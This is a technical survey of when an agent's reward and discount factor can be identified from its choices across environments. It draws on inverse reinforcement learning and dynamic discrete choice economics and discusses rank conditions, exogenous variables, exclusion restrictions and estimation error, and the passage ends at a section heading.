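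However, the test would not detect a wrong discount factor. Both theorems take the discount factors as known, and in this example every β strictly between 0 and 1 has its own set of utilities that fits both environments. An analyst who assumed β = 0.9 would conclude that staying is worth 0 in state 1 and 0.70 in state 2, and that moving is worth −1.33 in state 1 and 2.04 in state 2. These utilities reproduce all the choice probabilities in the table. The choice probabilities rule out only β = 0, because an agent that ignored the future would behave the same way in both environments.

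### One kernel and two discount factors

The environments may also differ only in the agent's discount factor. In the simplest case, one of the two discount factors is zero, and the agent with that discount factor chooses as though it were in its last period. As in the earlier comparison of an agent's last two periods, subtracting this agent's log odds from those of the agent with discount factor β leaves β(Q_a − Q_b)V for each pair of actions a and b. This determines V up to a constant if the stacked differences Q_a − Q_b have rank n − 1.

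Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues shows that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for any two different discount factors. When both environments have the same kernel, an error that fits both satisfies

w1 − w2 = Q_a z, where z = β1w1 − β2w2.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Q_a z is the same for every action, and (Q_a − Q_b)z = 0. If the rank is n − 1, z equals a constant c in every state. Then w1 − w2 = c and β1w1 − β2w2 = c, so w1 and w2 are also constant, and the error only adds a constant to the reward.

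If the rank is lower, some function z varies across states but has the same expected value next period, y, under every action. Setting w1 = (z − β2y)/(β1 − β2) and w2 = (z − β1y)/(β1 − β2) then gives a non-constant error in the reward that is consistent with the agent's choices in both environments.

The condition involves only the transitions, so any two different discount factors work in principle. But if the two factors are close, dividing by β1 − β2 turns small errors in the choice probabilities into large errors in the reward.

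Environment A meets the condition because the difference between its two transition matrices has rank 1. The log odds of moving from state 1 are β with the true utilities and 1 − β with the normalised utilities.

| Discount factor | Log odds of moving from state 1, true utilities | Normalised utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The true and normalised utilities predict the same probability of moving only at β = 0.5, the discount factor at which the analyst first observed the agent. At β = 0.9, an agent with the true utilities moves with probability 0.711, while the normalised utilities predict 0.525.

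To recover the true utilities, let d and d' be the values of V(2) − V(1) at β = 0.5 and β = 0.9. The utility of staying must differ between the states by the same amount at both discount factors, so 0.5 + 0.5d = 0.9 + 0.1d'. In state 1, the gain in utility from moving instead of staying must also be the same at both, so 0.5 − 0.5d = 0.9 − 0.9d'. The only solution is d = d' = 1, which again gives utilities of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

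This kind of variation seems harder to find when observing people. The observer would need two agents who want the same things but have different, known discount factors, and economists struggle to estimate even one person's discount factor. An experimenter could create some of the variation by announcing that each period may be the last. A 10 per cent chance of stopping, with nothing afterwards, multiplies the agent's discount factor by 0.9. But the experimenter would still have to know the original discount factor.

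### When two discount factors are not enough

Cao and colleagues use the same rank condition as Corollary 5 in a result about a single environment. If the reward depends only on the state, it cancels from the log odds and leaves β(Q_a − Q_b)V, so one agent's choices identify the reward whenever the stacked matrices Q_a − Q_b have rank n − 1. A second discount factor therefore removes the need to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

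Cao and colleagues show how to check the condition without computing a rank when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. The condition holds if and only if a chain of links connects every state to every other.

For example, the condition fails for a piece that must move to a neighbouring square of a chequerboard each turn. From a white square the piece can reach only black squares, and from a black square only white ones, so no link joins the two colours. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1/β from the reward on every black square changes no choice at discount factor β. With two discount factors, a more complicated change that also depends only on colour leaves choices unchanged at both. If the piece could also stay where it is, links would join the colours and the condition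 would hold.

A third discount factor sometimes identifies the reward when two don't. Rolland and colleagues describe an environment with three states and two actions in which the action affects the chances of reaching states 1 and 2 but not the chance of reaching state 3. The matrix for two discount factors has rank 4 instead of the required 5, so no two discount factors identify the reward. They use the example to show that two discount factors don't always determine behaviour under a third. But the ranks they report imply that the matrix for three different discount factors has rank 8, which is the 3n − 1 that Corollary 4 requires, so three discount factors do identify the reward in this environment.

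Cao and colleagues also study a problem with a continuous state, where the next state depends linearly on the agent's action, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. Their Theorem 7 implies that two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant only if the action affects the average of the next state. If the action changes only the amount of noise, the analyst can add a multiple of the state to the reward without changing the choices at either discount factor. They omit this condition when they state that two discount factors are always enough.

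### Numerical checks

Cao and colleagues tested their result in a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fit a reward to the choices of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, six times from different starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the choices almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the choices of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

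Rolland and colleagues computed the rank for 100 random draws of two environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It was 35 every time, the 2n − 1 that Theorem 3 requires. The draws after the first add little evidence, because a single success already implies that transitions drawn from a continuous distribution will almost always give rank 35. The rank is 35 if at least one of the matrix's 35-by-35 subdeterminants is nonzero. Each subdeterminant is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere.

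The gridworld is a better test because its transitions have a regular structure that could have lowered the rank. It has 100 squares and four actions: up, down, left and right. With probability 1 − α, the agent moves in the direction it chose, and with probability α it moves to a random neighbouring square. If it tries to leave the grid, it stays where it is. The reward depends on the square and the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up.

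Rolland and colleagues compared an environment with α = 0.4 and one with α = 0.2, using a discount factor of 0.9 in both. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Changing α alters the transitions from every square, so it easily exceeds the minimum of n − 1 differences. They also recovered the reward when they varied only the discount factor.

In all these experiments, the simulated agents followed the model exactly, and the researchers used the true transitions and choice probabilities. The results confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how well the method works on records of real behaviour. Cao and colleagues note that the method's accuracy with estimated probabilities depends on the ratio of the coefficient matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. If that ratio is large, the estimated reward can be far off even when the rank is correct.

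The pseudocode in the appendix to Rolland and colleagues has two errors. It inverts a matrix that is always singular, because the additive constant is undetermined, and it reverses the signs on the value function when computing the reward. Setting the value of one state in one environment to zero and then applying the identity avoids both errors.

The condition in Theorem 3 is necessary as well as sufficient, so an analyst whose environments don't meet it has to assume more about the reward, identify only part of it, or find another environment. Rolland and colleagues explore the first two options by restricting the reward to a combination of known features and by asking when a partly identified reward still predicts behaviour in a new environment. The third option does not always work. Their Corollary 6 shows that the reward cannot be identified from any number of environments when the next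 value of a state variable depends only on its current value, as the colour of the square does on the chequerboard.

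## Why exogenous variables block one method and serve the other

Most decision problems include something the agent cannot influence, such as demand for a shopkeeper, the weather for a firefighter, or the stock market for an investor. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if it evolves on its own, unaffected by the agent. They prove in Corollary 6 that when the state includes such a variable, no number of environments can identify an unrestricted reward. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment and affects how everything else evolves.

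### Why choices don't reveal a taste for good weather

Suppose the fleet manager is miserable when it rains, whatever he does with the engines. His choices won't reveal this, because rain lowers the utility of keeping an engine and of replacing it by the same amount, and neither choice changes the chance of rain tomorrow.

To prove the corollary, let z be the weather and x the rest of the state. Take any function g(z) and add it to the reward of every action. In a given environment, let R be the transition matrix of z, and let w be the solution of

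w = g + βRw,

so that w(z) is the discounted total of the bonuses the agent can expect. The solution exists because I − βR is invertible. Since the agent cannot affect z, the expected value of w next period is Rw after every action, and therefore

(I − βQ_a)w = g for every action a.

The bonus raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, w(z), which cancels from the log odds. Another environment may have a different R and β, and therefore a different w. But w still cancels, so the same g changes no choices there either.

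In environment A of the two-state example, where β = 0.5, suppose it rains half the time and the agent loses 3 units whenever it rains. The value of each state falls by 4.5 on wet days and by 1.5 on dry ones, but the agent still moves from state 1 with probability 0.622 in any weather.

If z takes m values, g contains m free numbers, one of which is the usual additive constant. The bus company with two depots and 90 mileage bands met the two-environment rank condition. If the state also includes a fuel price that is either high or low, there are 180 states. The condition then requires a rank of 359, but the rank cannot exceed 358.

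This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence z. But suppose the company lets the manager sign a fixed-price fuel contract. His dislike of high prices would affect what he does, and the old logbooks contain no information about that dislike.

### Slight or short-lived influence

A variable that the agent can barely influence causes almost as much trouble. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a good state (reward 1) and a bad state (reward 0). In one environment, the agent goes to the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In a second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it slightly.

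The rank condition holds no matter how small that increase is. Yet a reward with the opposite sign fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly, so an analyst with a finite sample could easily choose it. The mistake matters in a new environment where the agent can decide whether to stay in the good state. With β = 0.9 and shocks of scale 1, an agent with the true reward leaves the good state 34 per cent of the time, and an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves it 64 per cent.

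Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, describe another obstacle, which arises in models of market entry. The state in these models usually includes what the firm did last year and a market variable z, which the firm may or may not influence. They prove that any two environments of this kind leave at least as many numbers undetermined as z has values.

The proof is for games, but the same counting argument works for a single agent with k actions. Last year's action affects this year's utility but has no further effect on what happens next. Therefore, if an error in the reward fits both environments, the resulting errors in the two value functions can differ only by a function of z. With m values of z, this leaves (k + 1)m unknowns and km equations. A third environment adds m unknowns and km equations, so it can remove this ambiguity. It could not do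 so if z were exogenous.

### Excluding the variable from utility

Economists can use exogenous variables because they assume that some of them don't enter utility. If utility doesn't depend on z, adding g(z) to it violates this assumption unless g is constant. The assumption, called an exclusion restriction, therefore rules out the additions that make Corollary 6 true.

Suppose each bus always runs on either a long route or a short one. The route is exogenous because it never changes. An analyst who lets the reward depend on both mileage and route has 180 states, and cannot learn whether the manager dislikes having buses on long routes, however many such companies the analyst studies. An economist who assumes that the route doesn't affect utility has 90 mileage bands and two transition kernels, one for each route. If these kernels are those of the two depots, the economist can identify the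 utilities up to a constant.

The economist's assumption has two parts. One is that the route doesn't change the utility of replacing an engine relative to keeping it. If this is false, the estimated utilities will be wrong. The other is that the route doesn't add the same amount to both utilities. Choices cannot confirm this, but if it is false, the economist will still recover the utilities correctly apart from that amount, and will predict correctly as long as the manager cannot choose the routes.

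As in Chou's model, an excluded variable is informative only if it changes the future consequences of one action relative to another, as route length does. If the fuel price neither enters utility nor affects mileage, the manager would make the same choices at every price, so recording it would add no information about his utilities.

An agent can choose how exposed it is to a variable it cannot influence. In Bayer and colleagues' housing study, no single household can change a neighbourhood's past amenities, but each household decides whether to be living there when the neighbourhood improves or declines.

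### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in a particular new environment may not need to identify the reward. Suppose the analyst has observed the agent in environments 1 and 2 and wants to predict its choices in environment 3. The prediction is safe if every error in the reward that is consistent with the agent's choices in environments 1 and 2 is also consistent with its choices in environment 3.

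Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues reduces this to comparing ranks. The number of independent errors that fit the first two environments is 2n minus the rank of the matrix in Theorem 3. The number that fit all three is 3n minus the rank of the larger matrix in Corollary 4. These two numbers are equal if and only if every reward that fits the choices observed in the first two environments also predicts the correct choices in environment 3.

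The condition means that observing the agent in environment 3 would not narrow down the reward further. The analyst can check the condition without observing the agent there, but must know that environment's transition kernel and discount factor.

Rolland and colleagues test the theorem in a Windy Gridworld, which adds a wind direction to the 100 squares of their earlier maze, giving 400 states. At each step the agent moves as before, and the wind then pushes it one more square. A new wind direction is drawn at random each period, from a distribution that differs between environments. As Corollary 6 implies, the reward is never identified. Each additional environment narrows it down until there are four, after which more environments don't help. A reward that fits four environments predicts the agent's behaviour under any other distribution of winds.

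Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions, and the algebra supports this. The wind distribution enters the agent's problem only through an average of next period's values over the four directions. Any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four independent ones (some weights may be negative), so a fifth environment adds no information.

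But Corollary 6 accounts for only four of the free numbers behind the remaining ambiguity, one for each wind direction. About a hundred others, roughly one per square, remain because a given move in a given wind had the same effect in every environment. The predictions are therefore safe if only the distribution of winds changes, but would not be if the agent's own moves became less reliable.

The other test uses the Strebulaev–Whited model, a standard corporate finance model in which a firm chooses how much to invest each period. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, and the firm cannot influence its productivity. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, giving 400 states, and the firm can choose among 20 rates of investment. Rolland and colleagues compare two environments, in which productivity shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively.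 The rank is 552, but identification requires 799.

This leaves 248 free directions, and functions of productivity account for only 20 of them. The rest arise because the two environments differ only in the transition matrix for productivity. If the firm's investment choices link all the capital levels, the number of free directions is 400 − 19r, where r is the rank of the difference between the two productivity matrices. The reported figure matches r = 8. Even the highest possible value, r = 19, would leave 39 free directions, 20 for productivity and 19 for capital, because investment affects capital in the same way in both environments.

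Rolland and colleagues then raise the standard deviation of the shocks to 0.6, 15 times the largest in the observed environments. The condition in Theorem 11 holds, and an agent trained on the wrong reward behaves like one trained on the true reward. This transfer is easier than it looks because only the size of the shocks has changed. A different rate of depreciation would change how investment affects capital, and the predictions could then fail.

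Without identifying the reward, predictions can be guaranteed correct only for limited families of environments like these. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that if the new kernel could be any kernel close to some given one, exact prediction requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

### Predicting behaviour at a new discount factor

Corollary 12 applies when an analyst has observed an agent at two discount factors in the same environment. Two actions commute if taking them in either order leads to the same distribution of states. If some action commutes with every other action, any reward that fits both sets of choices also predicts the agent's behaviour at every other positive discount factor.

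The simplest case has an action that leaves the state unchanged. For that action, an error g in the reward must equal both (1 − β1)w1 and (1 − β2)w2. Substituting these into the condition for any other action a gives Q_a g = g, because β1 and β2 differ. No action changes the expected value of g, so the error adds the same expected amount in every period whatever the agent does. It therefore affects no choice at any discount factor.

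On an endless grid, going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up. This condition fails at the edges of the Windy Gridworld, but Rolland and colleagues find that two discount factors are still enough there to predict behaviour at a third. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Their three-state example shows that they cannot drop it altogether.

### Restricting the reward to known features

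To identify the reward itself, an analyst can assume it is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. The unknowns are then the d weights and the 2n values in the two environments. Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues adds the equations that link the features to the values. If no combination of the features is constant, a system of rank 2n + d identifies the reward, including its additive constant. If some combination is constant, the required rank is 2n + d − 1 and the additive constant remains unknown.

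In the investment model, the features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Output is productivity multiplied by next period's capital to the power 0.55. Rolland and colleagues report a rank of 803, which is the required 2 × 400 + 3, and recover the reward.

No combination of the features depends on productivity alone, so they cannot represent a bonus for high productivity. If Rolland and colleagues had included productivity as a fourth feature, they could not have identified its weight. A restriction helps only if it excludes the errors that the agent's choices cannot rule out.

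The same caution applies to Liu and Lin's result for games. They show that if a firm's payoff depends on its rivals' actions only through certain features, such as the number of active rivals, and the rivals' behavior varies enough, a single transition kernel can be enough to identify the payoff. This holds for almost every kernel, but kernels with an exogenous variable are among the exceptions. The restriction still lets the payoff vary freely with the state, so it doesn't rule out a bonus that depends only on exogenous demand.

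Magnac and Thesmar anticipated the general idea in a footnote. They remark that when there are finitely many states, a formula for utility with fewer parameters than unknown utilities is equivalent to a set of exclusion restrictions. In the investment model, three weights determine 8,000 utilities, so the utilities must satisfy 7,997 linear equations. "Equivalent" is a little loose, because an exclusion restriction sets two utilities equal and a formula usually implies more complicated equations.

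Even 7,997 equations may not be enough. If k is the firm's capital, a its rate of investment and δ the rate of depreciation, next period's capital is (1 − δ)k + ak. Adding

k − β[(1 − δ)k + ak]

to the reward is a form of potential shaping, so it changes no choice in any environment with the same β and δ. It is also a combination of two of the features, capital after depreciation and investment. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.90 therefore imply the same choices as the true weights. A firm with these weights gets more from the capital it holds but pays more for new capital, much as a higher scrap value can offset a higher entry cost. Changing the volatility of productivity doesn't help to tell the two firms apart.

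The reported rank of 803 is therefore surprising. It probably arises because the computation allows only 20 levels of capital, so it must round next period's capital to one of them or cut it off at the ends of the grid. The two sets of weights then imply slightly different choices, but only because of this approximation. An analyst could separate them properly by observing firms with two different discount factors, or by using the market price of capital goods to fix the weight on investment.

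## When beliefs, shocks or estimates are wrong

Whether analysts use an excluded variable or several environments, they infer the agent's utilities or discount factor from how its choices respond when its prospects change. This goes wrong if the agent's tastes changed too, if the agent didn't know its prospects had changed, or if the analyst is mistaken about how values turn into choices. Even when none of this happens, small errors in the data can produce large errors in the estimated utilities.

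### Different tastes in different environments

Some exclusion restrictions are easy to believe. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2013 study of game consoles by Lee, in which the expected quality of future games affects what a console will be worth later but not what it gives its owner now, because those games can't be played yet.

It is often harder to believe that two groups of people share one utility function. Norets and Tang suggest retirement as an application, because incomes evolve differently for different groups of workers, who might still get the same utility from the same income. But people choose their jobs, and someone who dislikes risk may look for a job with a steady income. The same dislike may also affect when they retire.

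Even a small difference in tastes between environments can distort the estimates. Suppose the agent in environment B of the two-state example is a different person, for whom state 2 is worth 1.1 instead of 1. She moves from state 1 with probability 0.591, whereas the first person would have moved with probability 0.583. An analyst who assumes the two people have the same utilities will conclude that state 2 is better than state 1 by 0.9 when the agent stays and by 0.7 when it moves. Both estimates are below 1, so neither is an average of the two people's tastes.

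The data also give no warning, because the choices still satisfy the one testable restriction in this example.

The best reply is to observe the same agent in every environment. Rolland and colleagues propose watching a single expert whose surroundings change over time while its reward stays fixed. They also note that researchers in robust reinforcement learning routinely vary the friction or the mass of objects in simulated environments. In those simulations, the reward stays the same because the designer sets it. With people, the analyst still has to assume that tastes didn't change along with the surroundings.

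### Agents who don't know what has changed

An agent responds to the transitions it expects, even if those expectations are wrong. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the expected transitions are the true ones ("perfect expectations"), but they acknowledge Manski's 1993 objection that people could not learn the true probabilities by observation. An optimal choice depends only on the observed state and the shocks, so everyone in exactly the same situation does the same thing, and nobody sees what the other actions would have led to.

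An agent can learn the consequences of an action it never takes in a given situation if the shocks do not affect what happens next. A manager may never replace an engine while his mechanic is on holiday, for example, but he can look at what happened after other managers replaced engines at the same mileage. This works only if there is a record of earlier cases, and there is none when a route or a tax rule has just changed. The assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct is easier to defend for an artificial agent that has learned by trial and error in the environment where the analyst observes it.

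Suppose the agent doesn't notice that two environments differ. With the same discount factor in both, it makes the same choices in both, and the equations that determine the value functions become

(I − βQ1_a)V1 − (I − βQ2_a)V2 = 0 for every action a.

Setting V1 and V2 to the same constant solves these equations and, if the rank condition holds, every solution has this form. The analyst therefore concludes that every state is equally valuable, and estimates the utility of each action as ln p_a plus a constant. An agent with this utility function has no reason to care which state comes next. This utility function fits the choices in both environments perfectly, so every testable restriction holds, however many states and actions there are.

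The table shows the utilities an analyst would estimate from environments A and B if the agent in A were the original one and the analyst assumed common tastes and correct beliefs.

| What is true in B | Chance of moving from state 1 in B | Estimated utility of staying (state 1, state 2) | Estimated utility of moving (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, correct beliefs | 0.583 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
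| State 2 is worth 1.1 | 0.591 | 0, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Agent expects three quarters of moves to succeed | 0.606 | 0, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.43 |
| Agent expects every move to succeed | 0.622 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| State 2 is worth 1.5 | 0.622 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so we cannot tell from these choices whether the agent in B has stronger tastes or does not know that half its moves will fail.

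Exclusion restrictions fail in the same way. If the agent doesn't know that the excluded variable affects its prospects, its choices don't respond to the variable, and β = 0 solves the analyst's equation exactly. In the Medicare example, a patient who has never heard of the $2,510 threshold behaves like one who knows about it and doesn't care about the future.

One solution is to survey people about what they expect, in the form of probabilities, which the analyst can use in place of the observed frequencies. The identification proofs do not change, because Q_a enters the agent's problem only as what the agent believes. This is difficult in practice because the proofs require a probability for every next state after every action in every current state, including actions the respondent has never considered. To predict behaviour under a new policy, the analyst would also need to know what people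 will believe under it. Magnac and Thesmar refer readers to Buchinsky and Leslie (1997) on what happens when people form expectations in other ways, but do not pursue the question.

### Shocks from an unknown distribution

With two actions, the agent chooses a over K with probability F(v(s,a) − v(s,K)), where F is the distribution function of the difference between the two shocks. The analyst inverts F to recover the difference in value. If the agent chooses a 75 per cent of the time, the logit rule gives a value difference of 1.10, while normally distributed shocks with the same variance give 1.22. The gap is larger when the agent rarely chooses one of the actions. If it chooses a 99.9 per cent of the time, the two figures are 6.91 and 5.61.

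Norets and Tang show that if the analyst doesn't know F, the choices identify only a set of utilities, even when the analyst has a formula for utility or knows, say, that it never rises with a bus's mileage. They use Rust's bus model to show how large the set can be. When utility is linear in mileage, the set includes parameters five times as large as the ones that generated the data. Without linearity, it includes utilities that differ from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand. Abbring and Daljord report that if F can be any continuous distribution, every discount factor β from 0 to 1 fits the choices.

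Predictions are much less sensitive to the assumed distribution F. In the bus model, Norets and Tang find that at most mileages the range of predicted choice probabilities is small compared with the sampling error in the original choice probabilities. One reason may be that the analyst uses the same F twice, first to turn probabilities into values and then to turn the new values back into probabilities, so part of the error cancels. At a few mileages, the assumed distribution still matters. Their method also lets researchers restrict particular quantiles of F to see how far the distribution can depart from the logit before a conclusion changes.

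In *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables*, Chen (2017) uses an exclusion restriction to recover F itself. The excluded variables discussed so far change the future without changing current utility. Chen needs the reverse, a variable z that changes the current utility of one action but doesn't help predict the next state, given that action and the other variables, w.

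Chen's example is a firm that decides whether to replace a machine. If it does, it receives the old machine's scrap value, z, and pays the price of a new one, c. The variables in w are c and the machine's history of use. The probability of replacement is then

F(z − c + λ(w)),

where λ(w) combines the running cost of the old machine with the difference in future value. Because λ doesn't depend on z, the analyst can hold w fixed and watch how the probability of replacement rises with z, which traces out F. The analyst must also know the discount factor and one quantile of F, for example that its median is zero. Once F is known, the running costs follow as in the ordinary model.

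This is consistent with Norets and Tang's result, which assumes that the state takes finitely many values. In Chen's model, z is continuous and must vary widely. If it varies only over a limited range, the choices reveal F only over a corresponding range. Each additional action requires another excluded variable.

The price of a new machine would not work as z, because today's price helps to predict tomorrow's. Chen considers the scrap value a better candidate, provided that the manager estimates it from the machine's use and the current price, plus some independent noise. The analyst can test whether z predicts the next state. But a machine with a hidden fault is likely to have a low scrap value for months, and the fault probably also makes it more expensive to run. In that case, z would predict its own later values and be related to the running cost.

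Another approach is to assume a formula for utility and leave F unspecified. Buchholz, Shum and Xu do this for models with two actions in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They identify the formula's parameters through a recursive equation for the quantiles of the shocks, and their estimators are simple to compute.

Machine-learning researchers have a problem equivalent to the unknown shock distribution, because nobody observes the bonus that makes the agent's behaviour random. Rolland and colleagues state that their results also hold with any strongly convex penalty on the choice probabilities in place of the entropy bonus, but the analyst still has to know which penalty applies. With a penalty of −2Σ√p(a|s), for instance, an action that the agent takes 75 per cent of the time is ahead by 0.85, compared with 1.10 under the entropy bonus. Rolland and colleagues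 leave open whether a different penalty would describe real people better.

Strong convexity is also not quite enough. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities, an agent with two actions never takes one worth at least 1 unit less than the other. An observer can then infer only that the gap is at least 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this by assuming that the slope of the penalty becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so that the agent takes every action with positive probability.

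### Estimated transitions

Both methods require the analyst to check a rank condition, usually with estimated transition probabilities. This check is unreliable because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Suppose the fleet manager's records include the weather, so no number of depots can identify an unrestricted reward. In any finite set of records, it will have rained slightly more often after one action than after the other. The estimated matrices will make it look as though the manager can influence the weather, so the rank condition will appear to hold.

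Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues replaces the rank with a measure of how far the matrix is from losing rank. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix for two environments always has one zero singular value because of the additive constant, so the rank condition holds exactly when the second smallest singular value is positive.

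Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the difference between them can stretch a vector. With k actions, the true environments satisfy the rank condition if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

ε√(2k) max(β1, β2).

The theorem as printed refers to the second smallest eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values. Eigenvalues are defined only for square matrices, and this matrix, with kn rows and 2n columns, is square only when there are two actions. The proof relies on Weyl's inequality, which bounds the change in each singular value by the spectral norm of the error in the matrix. Stacking k actions and two environments multiplies the error by at most √(2k) max(β1, β2).

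For environments A and B of the two-state example, the second smallest singular value is 0.129. With two actions and β = 0.5, the threshold is ε, so an analyst needs to know that every estimated matrix is within 0.129 of the truth.

Theorem 9 says how much data this takes. With N observations of each action, spread evenly over n states, the error is at most

n√(ln(nk/δ)/(2N)) + 2(n + 1)ln(nk/δ)/(3N)

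with probability at least 1 − δ. In the two-state example, about 760 observations of each action in each environment are enough for 95 per cent confidence. The bound grows quickly with the number of states. For a maze with 100 squares and four actions, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 in one environment takes about 450 million observations of each action. The theorem covers the worst case, so far fewer would probably do in practice.

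Passing the test in Theorem 8 shows that the rank condition holds, but failing it may just mean that the analyst has too little data. The test also doesn't account for errors in the choice probabilities or measure how accurate the estimated reward will be.

### Environments that are nearly alike

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Their example with a good state and a bad state meets the condition, but a reversed reward nearly fits both environments. Let κ be the small amount by which one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there. If κ is 0.05, an agent in the bad state takes the better action about 51 per cent of the time, and with a reversed reward it would take that same action about 49 per cent of the time. Telling the two rewards apart with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes about 5,000 visits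 to the bad state, and 25 times as many if κ is 0.01.

Choosing the reversed reward is costly in a third environment, where the good state lasts forever and the agent's only real decision is whether to leave the bad one. With the true reward, it stays in the bad state 21 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays there 96 per cent of the time, which costs it 4.81 units of discounted utility. (The formula printed for the third environment has a different state in it, but these are the transitions that reproduce the reported loss.)

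Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of the angle between environments. The errors in the reward that fit the choices in one environment form a subspace, a flat surface through the origin. The subspaces for two environments always share one direction, the additive constant, so the first *principal angle* between them is zero. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and when it is small, some error other than a constant nearly fits both environments.

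Their Theorem 3.10 turns the angle into a guarantee. Suppose that, judged by the estimated reward, the observed behaviour is nearly optimal in both environments. If an agent then trains on that reward in any other environment, the loss it suffers under the true reward is at most

C / sin²(θ/2)

times the shortfall in the observed environments, where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the range of rewards, the discount factor and the penalty. The proof pictures two strips that cross at the angle θ. The choices in each environment place the true reward somewhere in one strip, so it must lie where they overlap, and the overlap gets longer as the strips become more nearly parallel. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

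In the two-state example, the angle θ between environments A and B is only 8.1 degrees, so the factor 1/sin²(θ/2) is about 199. This is why a taste difference of 10 per cent had such a large effect on the estimates. If moving never succeeded in B, the angle would be 26.6 degrees and the factor about 19. An experimenter who can choose the second environment should therefore make it as different from the first as possible.

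The theorem is more useful for comparing environments than for computing errors, because C is very large. With the entropy bonus, rewards between −1 and 1, and β = 0.9, one of its factors is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case. C also grows as the agent's behaviour becomes less random, because an agent that hardly ever takes the inferior action gives little information about how much worse that action is. With the square-root penalty described above, C does not grow exponentially with 1/(1 − β).

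Simulations support the comparison. They recovered a reward from observations of two agents in a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. When the wind was more likely to push the agents, the angle between the environments was larger and the recovered reward was closer to the true one. That reward also worked better with a south wind and in a calm grid where the actions had swapped directions.

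Theorem 3.11 also guarantees that a reward estimated from a single environment will work approximately in a new one if the largest principal angle between the two is small. So an analyst with observations from only one environment can still make reasonable predictions about slight changes to it.

The theorems extend to agents that are not quite optimal, but with an extra error term. Unlike sampling error, this term does not shrink as the analyst collects more data. If the agent makes systematic mistakes, the analyst will only measure those mistakes more precisely.

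### Weak identification

Economists call the corresponding problem weak identification. A rank condition holds, but so narrowly that sampling error outweighs the information it provides. The problem is familiar from instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate the effect of one variable on another. Chen compares excluded variables to these instruments.

In Magnac and Thesmar's equation for the discount factor, L = βDm, a small Dm magnifies any error in L. Suppose L is 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.02, and Dm is 0.129. Then the best estimate of β is 0.31, and the range is 0.15 to 0.46. If L and Dm were both a tenth as large, with the same margin of error, the best estimate would still be 0.31, but the range would be −1.2 to 1.9, which includes every discount factor between 0 and 1. If Dm is also an estimate, the usual standard error for β can be badly misleading, because it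 relies on an approximation that fails when Dm might be zero.

The standard remedy is to test each value of β separately and report every value the data do not reject, as Abbring and Daljord recommend for their own equation. If identification is weak, the reported range is wide, as it should be. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues apply similar reasoning to predictions in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, where they derive the tightest possible bounds on a policy's effect when choices identify only a set of utilities. For a single number, such as the average effect on welfare, these bounds form an interval. Their confidence intervals are uniformly valid, meaning that their accuracy in large samples does not depend on how close the model is to a case where identification fails.

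The principal angle depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so an experimenter can use it to choose environments before observing any choices. Economists' confidence sets, which depend on the choices and the sample size, show what a particular data set can rule out. Machine-learning researchers who recover rewards from several environments could use both, since a bound with a constant in the hundreds of millions gives little information about the error in any one estimate.

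*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats statistical inference for the two fields together. An efficient estimator has the smallest variance that the model allows in large samples. When two environments are only a few degrees apart, even that variance can be too large for the estimate to be useful.

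## Whether the two sets of theorems are the same

Weak excluded variables and nearly identical environments cause the same problem because economists and machine-learning researchers often solve the same equations. An economist who assumes that a bus's route doesn't affect utility and a machine-learning researcher who compares two depots can end up with the same matrix. Chou derived the economist's rank condition in 2016, and Rolland and colleagues derived the machine-learning one in 2022. The argument below connects the two conditions using only equations from those papers, but neither paper makes it.

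### An excluded variable as an environment label

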